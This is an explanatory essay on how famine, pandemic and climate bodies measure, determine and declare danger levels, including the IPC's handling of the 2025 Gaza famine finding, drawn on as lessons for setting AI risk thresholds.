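# Declaring AI danger levels: lessons from famine, climate, pandemic and other hazard scales

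## What does it mean to declare a danger level?

A hazard classification scale is a published set of ordered danger levels, with criteria for placing a situation in each. The scale for hunger has famine as its top level. The system for disease outbreaks is simpler, since the World Health Organization (WHO) either raises a formal international alarm or does not. Climate science has no such scale, but governments and scientists have agreed on a procedure for turning thousands of studies, some of which conflict, into joint findings. In each of these fields, anyone can look up who examines the evidence, what rules they follow and who endorses the result.

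No public body has an agreed procedure for stating that an AI system has crossed a danger threshold (the value or condition that separates one level from the next). In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, food, medicines and aviation. They found that government agencies in those four industries commonly set the acceptable level of risk and make companies prove that they stay within it. For instance, the US nuclear regulator requires operators to show that a reactor's yearly chance of core damage is below one in 10,000. AI developers, by contrast, mostly governed themselves. Several laws have taken effect since that October 2024 survey, but companies and legislators still each set their own thresholds.

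### The three systems

The famine scale, formally the Integrated Food Security Phase Classification (IPC), began in Somalia in 2004 as a tool of the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. According to UN News' *What is famine?*, a partnership of 19 organisations ran it by March 2024, and analysts had used it in more than 30 countries. The partners include the World Food Programme, UNICEF and Oxfam. They rate how badly people in an area lack food, in five phases: minimal, stressed, crisis, emergency and famine. They publish a map coloured by phase, an estimate of how many people are in each phase, and often a projection for the months ahead.

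The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is a body of governments that the UN's weather and environment agencies set up in 1988. Volunteer scientists assess published research for the panel, which does none of its own. Every several years they write long reports, each with a short summary that government delegates approve line by line. The reports present findings, many with a stated degree of certainty, rather than one overall danger level.

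The Director-General of the WHO, the UN's health agency, decides whether an event is a "public health emergency of international concern" (PHEIC) under a treaty called the International Health Regulations. A PHEIC is an extraordinary event that endangers other countries through the spread of disease and may need a coordinated international response, according to the definition reproduced by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body. The decision is yes or no, and it comes with advice to governments. A higher level, the "pandemic emergency", was added later.

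### Measuring, determining, declaring, responding

When people say that someone "declared a famine", they usually treat four separate acts as one. The first is measurement, the collection of data about the situation. The second is determination, the technical finding that the situation has or has not crossed a threshold. The third is declaration, the official public announcement of that finding. The fourth is response, which may not follow.

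The IPC famine scale keeps measurement strictly separate from classification. The IPC collects no primary data. Its partners measure children's arms, record deaths and ask households how they are getting food; where they cannot reach a place, they use mobile phone surveys or satellites. Analysts from government, UN agencies and charities then meet, typically for a week, and agree on a phase. According to the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.1* (2021), the whole cycle takes one to three months, excluding planning. If the analysts find famine, the Famine Review Committee, a group of independent experts, checks the finding before publication.

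The IPC (2024) says in a fact sheet that it does not issue "Famine declarations" and that governments or international agencies have typically made the formal statement. An IPC finding of famine also does not commit anyone to send food. The manual describes decisions about action as "a separate and distinct process".

At the WHO, the Director-General carries out two of the steps. In WHO's *Epidemic of Ebola Disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026), the formal statement of 17 May 2026, the Director-General was "hereby determining" that an outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Uganda was an international health emergency. Three days later, in remarks that the WHO (2026) published, the Director-General described the same act to reporters with the words "I declared". The Director-General had consulted the two countries' health ministers before the determination but had not yet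 convened the expert committee that advises on such emergencies, which had never happened before. The committee met afterwards, and WHO's *First meeting of the IHR Emergency Committee regarding the epidemic of Ebola* (2026) set out temporary recommendations on 22 May.

| System | Who measures | Who makes the determination | Who makes the declaration | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famine scale | Aid agencies, governments and other partners on the ground | Analysts in the country, with a check by the Famine Review Committee | Governments or senior UN officials | Governments, donors and aid agencies |
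| International health emergency | National health authorities, which must notify the WHO | The Director-General | The Director-General | Governments, with WHO advice |
| Climate panel | Researchers worldwide | Volunteer scientists who write the reports | Governments, which approve the summary with the scientists | Governments, through separate treaties and laws |
| AI models under company frameworks | Mainly the developer | The developer | The developer, if anyone | The developer |

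The last row is slightly simplified. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all promised by October 2024 to involve outsiders in their testing, as Behrens and Özcan record, and OpenAI had also promised independent audits. But the company still made the decision after outsiders advised or checked. It is hard to find another row in which the party with the most to lose from an alarm controls every step.

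Having different bodies make the technical finding and the declaration does not guarantee a good result, though. Devex's *Are slow famine declarations costing lives?* says governments have considerable influence over whether a declaration follows a finding. A government may deny a famine to hide weakness or punish a separatist region, or exaggerate hunger to attract donors' money. Mark Lowcock, a former head of UN humanitarian affairs, claims that someone blocked a famine declaration for Ethiopia's Tigray region during his tenure, but others dispute this.

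### False alarms and missed alarms

Whoever determines a danger level can err by announcing a danger that does not exist (a false alarm) or by failing to announce one that does (a missed alarm).

Suppose an agency monitors 100 districts, ten of which are in famine. Its surveys are noisy, so some districts look worse than they are and some look better. With a strict cut-off, the agency flags seven districts and is right about six, so it misses four famines and raises one false alarm. It then lowers the cut-off, flags 21 districts and is right about nine. Now it misses only one famine but raises twelve false alarms. These figures are invented, but whenever the surveys stay the same, lowering the cut-off can only add alarms, some true and some false. To reduce both missed famines and false alarms, the agency needs better measurements.

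Where to put the cut-off depends on what each error costs. Write *p* for the probability that the danger is real, *M* for the cost of a missed alarm and *F* for the cost of a false one. Raising the alarm is worthwhile when *p* × *M* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *F*, which rearranges to:

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If missing a famine is nine times as bad as a false alarm, the agency should issue a warning when the probability of famine reaches 10 per cent. If it is 99 times as bad, 1 per cent is enough. This calculation assumes *F* is fixed, which probably favours warning too much, because donors who have responded to two false alarms may ignore the third warning even when the famine is real.

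The famine scale sets a very high bar for its top level, though this reasoning might suggest a low one. An area qualifies only when extreme hunger, child malnutrition and deaths all pass set thresholds. In the 15 years to October 2024, the IPC counted only four confirmed famines: Somalia in 2011, South Sudan in 2017 and 2020, and Sudan in 2024. Missing data can hold up a classification altogether, as Michigan Public's *A declaration of famine is rare* (2025) points out. People are already dying by the time famine is declared, and the IPC agrees that action at that point is late.

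The high bar for declaring famine is tolerable because the scale also has lower thresholds. Aid agencies plan their help from the third phase, crisis, and the World Food Programme's chief economist, Arif Husain, told UN News that their whole aim is never to reach the fifth, famine. In March 2024 the programme estimated that 309 million people in 72 countries were at crisis level or worse. The partners can accept more false alarms at the level that triggers ordinary aid and keep the word "famine" for cases that few people can dispute. A system with a single threshold has to use the same cut-off for both purposes.

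For AI, a false alarm would mean costly safeguards on a harmless model or a delay in releasing a useful one, while a missed alarm would put a dangerous model into wide use. At least one developer's written policy has leaned towards risking false alarms. Behrens and Özcan read Anthropic's October 2024 policy as requiring the company to verify that a model lacked a dangerous ability, rather than merely fail to observe it. Taken to its conclusion, that policy leads to a precautionary determination, in which the decision-maker treats a threshold as crossed because nobody can rule it out.

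### Past, present and future harm

A danger level may describe harm that has already happened, is happening now or may happen later. A lot of confusion about scales comes from not asking which of these someone is rating.

The famine scale mainly rates harm in progress. One of its criteria is a death rate, so an area cannot be classified as currently in famine until a good number of people have died. There is a time lag between lack of food, malnutrition and death, according to the manual. The IPC also issues projections of famine and "risk of Famine" statements, which news reports often confuse. A projection describes the most likely course of events. A risk statement describes a worse course that has a realistic chance of happening, and the IPC does not count it as a classification. In a recent case, analysts found that displaced people around Baidoa in Somalia were at risk of famine in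 a plausible worst-case scenario. IPC's *SOMALIA* (2026), an update from November, reported that this risk was receding.

Statements about the future are also harder to judge afterwards. In March 2024 the Famine Review Committee projected famine in northern Gaza at any time between mid-March and May. The IPC's October 2024 fact sheet lists this projection with earlier ones for Yemen in 2018 and Somalia in 2022, and none of the three appears among its confirmed famines. The committee did confirm a famine in Gaza later, in 2025. When a projected famine does not occur, the projection may have been a false alarm, or it may have brought in the food that prevented the famine, and nobody can tell which from the outcome alone.

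The WHO's alarm depends on both the present and the future. An event must already be happening, such as people getting sick with Ebola, but the Director-General judges it largely by what it could do next in other countries. The climate panel covers past warming and its causes, present effects on people and nature, and future effects. It projects what would follow from a given path of emissions but doesn't predict which path governments will take.

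### What there is to rate in AI

Two families of terms are in use for AI, and they belong to different ends of this range. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) was written for the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries. It defines an AI incident as an event, or series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The harm may be injury to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of human rights or of certain legal protections, or damage to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to such harm. When a hospital's AI system sends urgent patients to the back of the queue, it is an incident if they are harmed as a result and a hazard if a nurse notices the fault in time. *Designing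 Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also adopts an "effects-based" definition of an incident, one that starts from what happened in the world.

The OECD already runs a monitor that picks incidents and hazards out of news reports, and Perset and colleagues propose 29 criteria for describing them. In the terms above, this is measurement. Nobody uses the resulting record to determine that a given AI system has reached a given level of danger.

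A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability in an AI model at which a company or a law requires stronger safeguards. For example, the model might be able to give an untrained person real help in making a biological weapon. A model can reach the threshold before anything has gone wrong or anyone has been harmed. The rating describes what someone could do with the model, so it is further from actual harm than any famine projection, which at least starts from hungry people in a known place. Developers test for such abilities, and a test score is a proxy indicator, a measurement used in place of something important that can't be measured directly.

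An AI danger level would mean little unless readers knew whether it rated incidents or capabilities, because a system can easily rate high on one and low on the other. A mediocre system used in thousands of hospitals may cause many incidents without coming near any capability threshold, while a model that could help someone make a weapon may have caused none because its developer has not released it yet.

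Whether a danger level describes incidents or capabilities affects the three questions on which AI can be compared with older systems: what evidence is enough, who decides, and when. Findings about incidents come after the fact and rest on a record of harm, which outsiders can often collect. Findings about capabilities rest mostly on test results, and the developer controls access to the model. They are most useful before release, when there is no harm to cite as evidence.

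## How is famine declared when evidence is incomplete?

In a war, an army or government often controls access to starving people, much as an AI developer controls access to its model. Fighting contributed to all four famines on the IPC's 2024 list. Analysts in such places often lack the surveys they want. The IPC has written rules for reaching a finding from incomplete evidence, which cover what evidence counts, how much is enough and who checks the result.

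### The phases in numbers

Analysts rate households first and areas second. An area takes the most severe phase that affects at least 20 per cent of its people. If 12 per cent of a district's people are in phase 4 and another 10 per cent are in phase 3, then 22 per cent are in phase 3 or worse, and the whole district goes on the map as phase 3. The main cut-offs in the IPC manual are these:

| Phase | What households face | Children acutely malnourished, by weight for height | Deaths per 10,000 people per day |
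|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Minimal | They meet their needs in ways they can keep up | Under 5% | Under 0.5 |
| 2. Stressed | They eat just enough but cannot afford some other essentials | 5–9.9% | Under 0.5 |
| 3. Crisis | They go short of food, or avoid it by selling things they need to earn a living | 10–14.9% | 0.5–0.99 |
| 4. Emergency | They have large gaps in food, or avoid them only by desperate measures | 15–29.9% | 1–1.99 |
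| 5. Catastrophe or famine | They have an extreme lack of food after trying everything | 30% or more | 2 or more |

Analysts classify households as in "catastrophe" and areas as in "famine". An area is in famine when at least 20 per cent of households have an extreme lack of food, at least 30 per cent of children under five are acutely malnourished, and at least two people in every 10,000 die each day. In a city of a million people, that is 200 deaths a day. Analysts count deaths from disease in people weakened by hunger, but not deaths from injuries, such as those caused by bombing. If the overall death rate is below two but its margin of error includes two, they may instead use the death rate for children under five, with a cut-off of four deaths a day per 10,000 such children.

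The 30 per cent figure applies when surveyors weigh and measure children. Measuring a child's upper arm with a tape is quicker, but it usually finds fewer malnourished children, so the manual has a lower cut-off of 15 per cent for this method. An arm measurement result above 15 per cent can mean either phase 4 or phase 5, and analysts have to use other evidence to decide between them.

These rules are in version 3.1 of the manual, from August 2021, which the Famine Review Committee still cited in December 2025. It differs little from the IPC's *Technical Manual Version 3.0* (2019), adding one more questionnaire, the Food Insecurity Experience Scale, to the table of thresholds and making editorial changes. Version 3.0 had made larger changes, expanding the rules for famine and for places that aid workers cannot reach, and adding a grade called "famine likely".

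### From field data to a published finding

Analysts first score each piece of evidence for reliability, based on whether the method was sound and whether the data are recent. A phone survey has a sound method if it covers at least 150 households in a place where more than 75 per cent of households own a working phone. With 90 interviews and 60 per cent phone ownership, the method is "limited". Data from the current season are timely, while data up to six months old from another season are of limited use because analysts have to infer the present from them. Evidence scores R2, or reliable, if it is good on both counts, R1+ if it is good on one, and R1− if it is limited on both.

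The IPC also has a score of R0 for places that are closed or nearly closed to aid workers, where it accepts what people can learn in a few hours on the ground. They may fly in by helicopter, count graves, or measure the arms of people who have just walked out of the area.

An ordinary classification needs at least one direct measurement of food consumption or livelihoods that scores R1+ for reliability, plus four other pieces of evidence. The best-supported classifications have two direct measurements that score R2, plus six other pieces. One to three stars on the map show the strength of the evidence, and areas below the minimum are grey.

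The analysts must then assign a single phase, using a method the IPC calls convergence of evidence, in which they judge the level from several imperfect sources together. The thresholds guide this judgment but do not determine it, because the indicators often disagree. For example, market prices may suggest crisis while a household survey suggests emergency. The analysts must write down which evidence supports their conclusion, which contradicts it, and why they gave more weight to one than the other. One bad survey is therefore unlikely to decide the result, but two competent teams could probably reach different phases from the same evidence.

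The analysts should, as a group, have expertise in areas such as nutrition, markets and farming. They aim for consensus, though not necessarily unanimity. An organisation that disagrees can record a minority view, and if the dispute is about phase 4, it can request a review by people who took no part in the analysis. The IPC also recommends showing the results to senior decision-makers before release. A reluctant government could use this step to interfere. CNBC Africa reports a later rule under which the IPC's own experts take over a government-led analysis within two weeks if there is evidence of famine and the government obstructs or delays. The team should publish within 15 days of finishing the analysis.

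A famine finding is reviewed before it is published. According to the IPC fact sheet, four things can trigger a review: the country team concludes that an area is in famine, the team cannot agree on whether it is, the IPC's central support unit has concerns, or a partner organisation asks for one. Experts who were not involved in the analysis first check whether the team followed the rules. The Famine Review Committee, which has four to six members, then examines the evidence and decides whether the classification is plausible. The IPC publishes the committee's report on its website with the country analysis.

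The committee sometimes disagrees with the analyses it reviews, in either direction. In South Sudan in 2020, the country team had rated Pibor County as phase 4, but the IPC Famine Review Committee (2020) used additional evidence to classify the western part of the county separately, as famine likely. FEWS NET, a US-funded network that forecasts food crises, belongs to the IPC partnership and does its own analyses, but it does not declare famine without a committee review (FEWS NET, 2024). World Peace Foundation's *Contemporary Famines and Near-Famines* (2024) records that the committee reviewed FEWS NET's analysis of northern Gaza in May 2024 and did not accept it. The committee found the supporting evidence too uncertain, and the different pieces of evidence did not agree.

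### Two grades of famine

The IPC has two grades of famine finding. The same three thresholds apply to both, but the grades differ in the evidence behind them.

Analysts normally need reliable direct measurements of all three outcomes (food, malnutrition and deaths) to assign the higher grade, famine with solid evidence. They can infer the food outcome if the other two are well measured. The malnutrition data must come from weight and height, or from the swelling that severe malnutrition causes, because arm circumference is not enough. The death rate must come from a representative survey.

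The lower grade, famine with reasonable evidence, requires clear evidence that two of the three thresholds have been crossed. Analysts must also reasonably judge from the other evidence that the third has probably been crossed. Arm measurements and hospital records of deaths are acceptable for this grade. If the evidence falls short of this standard, the country team and the committee can still agree on the lower grade after a long consultation, based on all the evidence and their expert judgement.

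Until 2022 the lower grade was called "famine likely", and the 2021 manual's public message for it was that the evidence was "not enough to confirm or deny the condition". The new name, "famine with reasonable evidence", no longer conveys that doubt. Readers will probably remember the first word, and the lower grade now sounds much closer to the higher one than it used to. The committee's finding on Gaza had this lower grade.

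### Gaza, August 2025

Analysts from several agencies assessed the Gaza Strip between 30 July and 4 August 2025. They could not agree on the two northern areas, North Gaza and Gaza Governorate (which contains Gaza City), and the case went to the IPC Famine Review Committee for its fifth review of Gaza since December 2023. The committee published its *Conclusions and Recommendations* (2025) on 22 August, 18 days after the analysis ended.

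The evidence on food was the strongest. In a July phone survey, 36 per cent of respondents in Gaza Governorate reported very severe hunger, at a level that indicates phase 5, compared with a threshold of 20 per cent. Supply figures also showed a shortage. No food had entered the Strip between 2 March and 19 May, and deliveries had stayed below the 62,000 tonnes a month that the population needs at minimum. One model estimated that 1,394 kilocalories were available per person per day, about two thirds of the recommended minimum.

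Nobody had been able to survey malnutrition properly. Humanitarian organisations had planned a survey for the ceasefire in early 2025, but fighting resumed before they could start. The committee had only arm measurements from children who came to vaccination campaigns, feeding programmes and clinics. In Gaza Governorate, more than 15 per cent of these children were malnourished, and the share was doubling about every four weeks.

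The committee also looked at arm measurements of pregnant and breastfeeding women. In its experience, when about 40 per cent of these women are malnourished, child malnutrition is usually at phase 5 levels. This pattern fitted Gaza Governorate better than Deir al-Balah, further south, where more than 40 per cent of the women were already malnourished but only 9 per cent of children were. The committee attributed this difference to adults going without food to protect their children.

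| Area | Very severe hunger (phone survey, July) | Malnourished children (arm circumference) | Deaths | Committee's finding to 15 August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza Governorate | 36% | Above 15%, doubling in 4 weeks | Inferred to be above the threshold | Famine with reasonable evidence |
| Deir al-Balah | 33% | 9%, doubling in 6 weeks | Judged to be below it | Emergency, with famine projected by the end of September |
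| Khan Younis | 22% | Below 15% | Judged to be below it | Emergency, with famine projected by the end of September |
| North Gaza | 28% | Too little data | Too little data | Not classified |

Deaths were the hardest part to assess. The analysis team could not reach a conclusion about them, so the committee made the inference itself. No one else checks that inference later in the procedure.

By 15 August, the health ministry in Gaza had attributed 240 deaths to malnutrition, 107 of them among children. The recent rate was about six a day across the whole Strip. The committee gave several reasons to think the true number was much higher. Nobody recorded deaths at home. When wounded patients died because malnutrition kept them from healing, doctors recorded the injury as the cause. An earlier household survey, covering October 2023 to January 2025, had found about twice as many deaths from all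 causes as the ministry had. Malnutrition was also rising exponentially, which in past famines has led to a similar rise in deaths. Despite the missing data, the committee concluded that the death rate in Gaza Governorate was already above two per 10,000 people per day.

These are good reasons to believe that deaths were undercounted, but they give little indication of by how much. The household survey found about one death per 10,000 people per day, including violent deaths, which is half the threshold. The survey also ended months before the period in question. The committee's conclusion includes no estimate of the actual death rate.

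The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, made this its main criticism (FDD, 2025). It calculated that the threshold would require 187 adult deaths a day, or 374 deaths of children, and said the recorded deaths were less than a hundredth of that. Its figure for children looks wrong, because it matches the child death rate applied to the governorate's whole population, and the rule applies that rate only to children under five. The 187 should also cover people of all ages, not just adults. But the main point holds, since even the ministry's six deaths a day for the entire Strip are about a thirtieth of 187. Part of the gap, though nobody knows how much, arises because the ministry counted only deaths it attributed to malnutrition, while the threshold also covers deaths from disease in hungry people.

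I would not call this a breach of the rules, since the lower grade requires only that the third threshold has probably been crossed.

That standard does require clear evidence for the other two thresholds, one of which depended on the arm measurements.

### The dispute over the arm measurements

Israel's government denied that there was a famine. It accused the IPC of lowering the malnutrition threshold from 30 to 15 per cent for this one report, and it challenged the sampling behind the malnutrition figure. The Washington Free Beacon's *UN-Backed Famine Watchdog Quietly Changed Standards* had already made the threshold accusation about a July IPC alert, which put malnutrition in Gaza City at 16.5 per cent, measured by arm circumference.

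The 15 per cent cut-off for arm circumference was already in the IPC's 2021 manual, in the rules for what was then "famine likely", and the committee had used it for Gaza since March 2024. The Free Beacon was therefore wrong to call it a new standard. It was right on the smaller points that the IPC's famine fact sheet does not mention arm circumference and that arm measurements cannot support the higher grade of famine.

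It is harder to say whether 15 per cent was the right cut-off for Gaza, because that depends on how arm-circumference results convert into weight-for-height results, and nobody had data from Gaza to check this. The IPC Famine Review Committee used nine surveys from elsewhere in the Middle East, and defended the choice on 19 December 2025 in *Additional Considerations from the Famine Review Committee Relating to Gaza Analyses* (2025). In those surveys, the median rate of malnutrition by weight for height was 1.9 times the median rate by arm circumference. Multiplying 16.5 per cent by 1.9 gives 31.4 per cent, just above the 30 per cent threshold.

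The margin is thin, since a ratio of 1.8 would give 29.7 per cent, just below the threshold, and the committee acknowledges that different ways of calculating the ratio give somewhat different answers. But malnutrition was rising fast. If the true ratio was only 1.5, the cut-off should have been 20 per cent, which an area at 16.5 per cent would reach in about eight days at a doubling time of four weeks. So if the trend continued, the choice of ratio affected the date of the finding more than the finding itself. The trend may not have continued, because more supplies began to enter Gaza in early August.

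The committee agreed that the children were not a random sample and that the bias could go either way. Parents may be more likely to bring in a child who looks ill, which would make the figure too high. But the screening was mostly meant to find new cases and left out children already in treatment, and many of the children who came were receiving extra food, both of which would make the figure too low. The committee thought that, on balance, the figure was probably too low. This is plausible, but only a proper survey could test it.

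Some of the committee's numbers also differed from those of the Nutrition Cluster, the group of aid agencies that supplied the data. The cluster updates its database almost daily and reports by whole month, while the committee used a copy from a single date and asked for half-monthly figures. This can matter when conditions change quickly. In a hypothetical month with malnutrition at 11 per cent in the first half and 16 per cent in the second, the monthly average would be 13.5 per cent, which would not show that malnutrition had passed the 15 per cent threshold. The committee said the actual differences were minor and changed none of its classifications.

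The committee also pointed out that it had used the same cut-off and kind of supporting information throughout, and that four of its five reviews of Gaza had not classified malnutrition as phase 5. This is decent evidence against the charge that it had been looking for a famine, though it does not show that the fifth review was correct.

### Areas without a rating

The committee thought that conditions in North Gaza were similar to or worse than those in Gaza Governorate, which was classified as in famine. The analysis team had estimated that 40 per cent of households in North Gaza were in catastrophe, against 30 per cent in Gaza Governorate. It had proposed at least an emergency rating for North Gaza and asked the committee whether the rating should be famine. The committee recommended no classification because there was too little evidence about the people still living there.

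In 2020 the committee could not classify the eastern part of Pibor County in South Sudan because it had less than the minimum evidence required. In 2024 it found famine in Sudan's Zamzam camp for displaced people. Food Security Portal reports that FEWS NET saw reasonable evidence of possible famine in two other camps, Abu Shouk and Al Salam, but that experts could neither confirm nor deny it.

The special rules for closed areas are of limited help because, even with R0 evidence, analysts need direct data on at least two of the three outcomes, and on all three for famine. Leaving an area unrated when those data are missing protects the credibility of the word "famine". The committee can say in its text, as it did for North Gaza, that a missing rating does not mean safety, but readers can easily overlook a grey patch on a map. The data requirement also gives an army or government that wants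 to avoid a famine finding a reason to keep surveyors out.

### Does the scale undercount hunger?

Critics of the Gaza finding argued that the IPC was too quick to identify famine, while other researchers think its scale makes it too slow to do so.

One criticism of the IPC's fixed death-rate threshold is that it can miss disasters in places where few children normally die. *Rethinking current famine classification* tests the IPC's thresholds against historical famines. During the Dutch Hunger Winter, infant deaths in the major cities reached about 3.4 per 10,000 per day in March 1945, four times the pre-war rate. Deaths among children aged one to four rose sevenfold, but only to 0.5 per 10,000 per day, because so few had died before the war. Both figures are below the IPC's cut-off of four for children under five. The under-five rate also leaves out children aged five to fourteen, who had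 the sharpest relative rise in deaths in several other famines.

Erin Lentz, Kathy Baylis, Hope Michelson and Chungmann Kim studied the scale's lower, more common ratings. The IPC had asked for an evaluation in 2021, according to UC Santa Barbara. A forecast looks wrong when the warning succeeds in preventing the hunger it predicts, so the researchers examined the ratings themselves, using nearly 10,000 assessments from 33 countries between 2017 and 2023.

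Researchers examined the 20 per cent line between "stressed" and "crisis", which is supposed to trigger aid. If analysts rated areas without regard to the line, about as many areas should fall just below it as just above. Instead, the ratings bunched just below it. When the data conflicted, analysts tended to rate an area just short of crisis.

The researchers also estimated how many people were in phase 3 or worse. Their total was 293 million, according to ChambanaToday, compared with the IPC's 227 million. By their estimate, the IPC missed 66 million acutely hungry people, or more than one in five.

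The total is less certain than the bunching because it is another estimate from imperfect data, with no true count to check it against. The bunching is harder to explain away, and it shows something about how careful people behave near a threshold. If the evidence is evenly split, choosing the lower rating makes sense only when a false alarm does at least as much harm as a missed one, which is hard to defend when a missed alarm leaves people without food. The analysts may have felt the lower rating was the cautious choice. The study cannot show whether they do the same at the famine line, because there have been far too few cases there for this kind of test.

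## How does the climate panel say how sure it is?

Famine analysts have to settle on one level, but the climate panel's authors can instead state how sure they are of each finding, using terms from fixed lists. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out these lists. The panel's Sixth Assessment Report, published from 2021 onward, used the same ones.

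### Two vocabularies

A likelihood term is a word or phrase tied to a fixed range of probabilities:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The ranges overlap. An outcome with a 95 per cent chance is both "likely" and "very likely", so "likely" gives only a minimum probability. If authors know enough to give a narrower range, such as 90 to 95 per cent, Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer that they use it instead of a term. "About as likely as not" means that the odds are near even, and authors may not use it to mean that they don't know.

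A confidence level rates how good the evidence is and how much experts agree. Authors grade the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. They grade agreement as low, medium or high. They then use these two grades to judge confidence on a five-step scale from very low to very high.

No formula converts the grades for evidence and agreement into a confidence level, so two teams could give the same grades and still report different confidence. *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* criticises the panel's confidence statements because they often rest on expert judgement rather than a repeatable process. The main safeguard is the "traceable account", a passage in which the team describes the evidence and explains its rating.

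The panel needs both scales because the same probability can rest on very different evidence. Someone who has tossed a coin 10,000 times and seen about 5,000 heads can put the chance of heads at 50 per cent with very high confidence. Someone who has just picked up a bent coin might also say 50 per cent, but only because no other number seems better. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore tell readers not to treat confidence as a probability. This changed the panel's previous guidance, under which "high confidence" meant about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct.

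### Choosing between the scales

Authors choose a scale according to how much they know. If they understand a process poorly or cannot measure it, they report only the grades for evidence and agreement. If they know the direction of a change but not its size, they give a confidence level where they can. If they can defend a range or a probability, they can use a likelihood term. They may then omit their confidence in the finding if it is high or very high, but should state it if it is lower. If the evidence is overwhelming, they may state the finding as fact, without qualifiers.

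In *Summary for Policymakers*, the short version of the Sixth Assessment Report's volume on physical science, Allan, Arias and colleagues use most of these options. They call it "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the atmosphere, ocean and land. They find it very likely that human influence contributed to surface melting in Greenland over the past two decades. For Antarctica's loss of ice, they report only limited evidence, with medium agreement, of human influence. They give no probability in the Antarctic case, so the finding does not mean that human influence there is unlikely.

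### Climate sensitivity, step by step

Equilibrium climate sensitivity is the amount the planet would eventually warm if the carbon dioxide in the air doubled. Scientists have argued about it for decades. The Charney Report, an American review from 1979, put it between 1.5 and 4.5°C, and the climate panel still gave that range in 2013.

The Sixth Assessment Report starts from several lines of evidence: studies of clouds and other processes that amplify or dampen warming, temperature records since the nineteenth century, reconstructions of ancient climates, and models checked against observations. An IPCC chart shows the results from these lines of evidence beside the combined assessment. Mastrandrea and colleagues use "robust evidence" to mean several good lines of evidence that are independent and consistent.

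The panel then decided that it could defend a range with a probability. Its best estimate was 3°C. It judged that the true value was likely between 2.5 and 4°C, and very likely between 2 and 5°C.

They were more confident in the low end of that wider range than in the high end, because the evidence ruled out very low values more firmly than very high ones. An early text of the report's first chapter gave the range without any confidence levels. The IPCC replaced that text, in a list of corrections, with a version that gives high confidence for the 2°C end and medium confidence for the 5°C end.

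This finding is more useful than "about 3°C" to a city planning its sea walls, because it gives a range and shows how certain each end is. The chance that the true value lies outside 2 to 5°C is at most about 10 per cent, and the upper limit is less certain than the lower one.

### What readers make of the words

Most readers do not interpret "very likely" as the panel intends. Budescu (2016), in *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*, describes an experiment with almost 11,000 people in 25 samples and 17 languages. The samples came from 24 countries, according to Fordham University, where Budescu is a psychologist. Participants read eight sentences from the panel's reports and estimated the probability each conveyed. One group read the sentences as printed and could consult the panel's table of probability ranges. The other group read sentences that included the range,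 for example "very likely (greater than 90%)".

| Term | Panel's range | Estimates inside the range, words only | Estimates inside the range, numbers added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 16% | 32% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 37% | 43% |
| Likely | 66–100% | 38% | 48% |
| Very likely | 90–100% | 19% | 37% |

In every sample, people's estimates were closer to 50 per cent than the authors intended. According to Fordham University, the vast majority took "very likely" to mean around 70 per cent, when the authors meant at least 90 per cent.

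Adding the numbers raised the average share of estimates inside the panel's range from 27 to 40 per cent, a result that FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* also reported. It also made people's answers more alike across languages. These few extra characters helped, but 60 per cent of the estimates still fell outside a range printed in the same sentence. Some people may have given their own view of the climate instead of the panel's. A range of 10 percentage points is also harder to hit than one of 33.

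Budescu also proposes redrawing the ranges to match ordinary speech and removing the overlaps. When the researchers derived new ranges from American answers, about 40 per cent of British and Australian estimates fell inside them, compared with 26 per cent for the panel's own ranges. But one version put "likely" at 40 to 75 per cent, so a "likely" outcome could have less than even odds. That may match ordinary usage, but it would be a poor guide for decisions such as how to design a dam. Printing the numbers seems the better remedy. The panel had not adopted it by 2021, when Allan and colleagues still used the words alone.

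Mastrandrea and colleagues cite evidence that people interpret a likelihood term differently depending on how serious they think the consequences would be. Readers may therefore take "unlikely" to mean one probability for a wet summer and another for a catastrophe.

### Vague findings and inconsistent scales

In 2010 the InterAcademy Council, an organisation of national science academies, reviewed the panel after errors came to light in its 2007 report. The reviewers found that authors had given "high confidence" to some statements with little evidence behind them and to others too vague to refute easily. Authors can therefore get a higher rating by making a claim vaguer. For instance, "Climate change will affect farming" deserves very high confidence but doesn't help a farmer. A forecast that maize yields in one district will fall by at least 10 per cent by 2050 would be much more useful,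 but would get a lower rating.

Mastrandrea and colleagues wrote their guidance partly in answer to this review. They ask authors to make findings general enough to fit the evidence but not so general that they lose their substance. The advice is sensible but hard to enforce, because no test shows when a sentence has become too vague. Mastrandrea and colleagues rely on each volume's review editors to keep the use of the terms consistent.

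The reviewers also objected that the panel's three working groups, which cover physical science, the effects of climate change and ways to limit it, had used different scales in 2007. This made it hard to compare a finding about rainfall with one about the cost of cutting emissions. IPCC's *Annex A* (2010) lists consistency across the groups as a goal of the new guidance.

The new guidance has only partly achieved this. In later interviews, lead authors explained the relation between confidence and likelihood in two quite different ways. Some of the inconsistency came from time pressure and weak oversight. But some of the difference between the groups is reasonable, because physicists can run a climate model hundreds of times and count the results, which isn't possible with a parliament's decisions.

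### Does consensus understate danger?

Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists tend to err "on the side of least drama". They found that the panel's reports had more often underestimated changes than exaggerated them, although sceptics often accuse it of alarmism. They suggested that scientific norms such as restraint and scepticism lead researchers to prefer the less alarming of two defensible statements.

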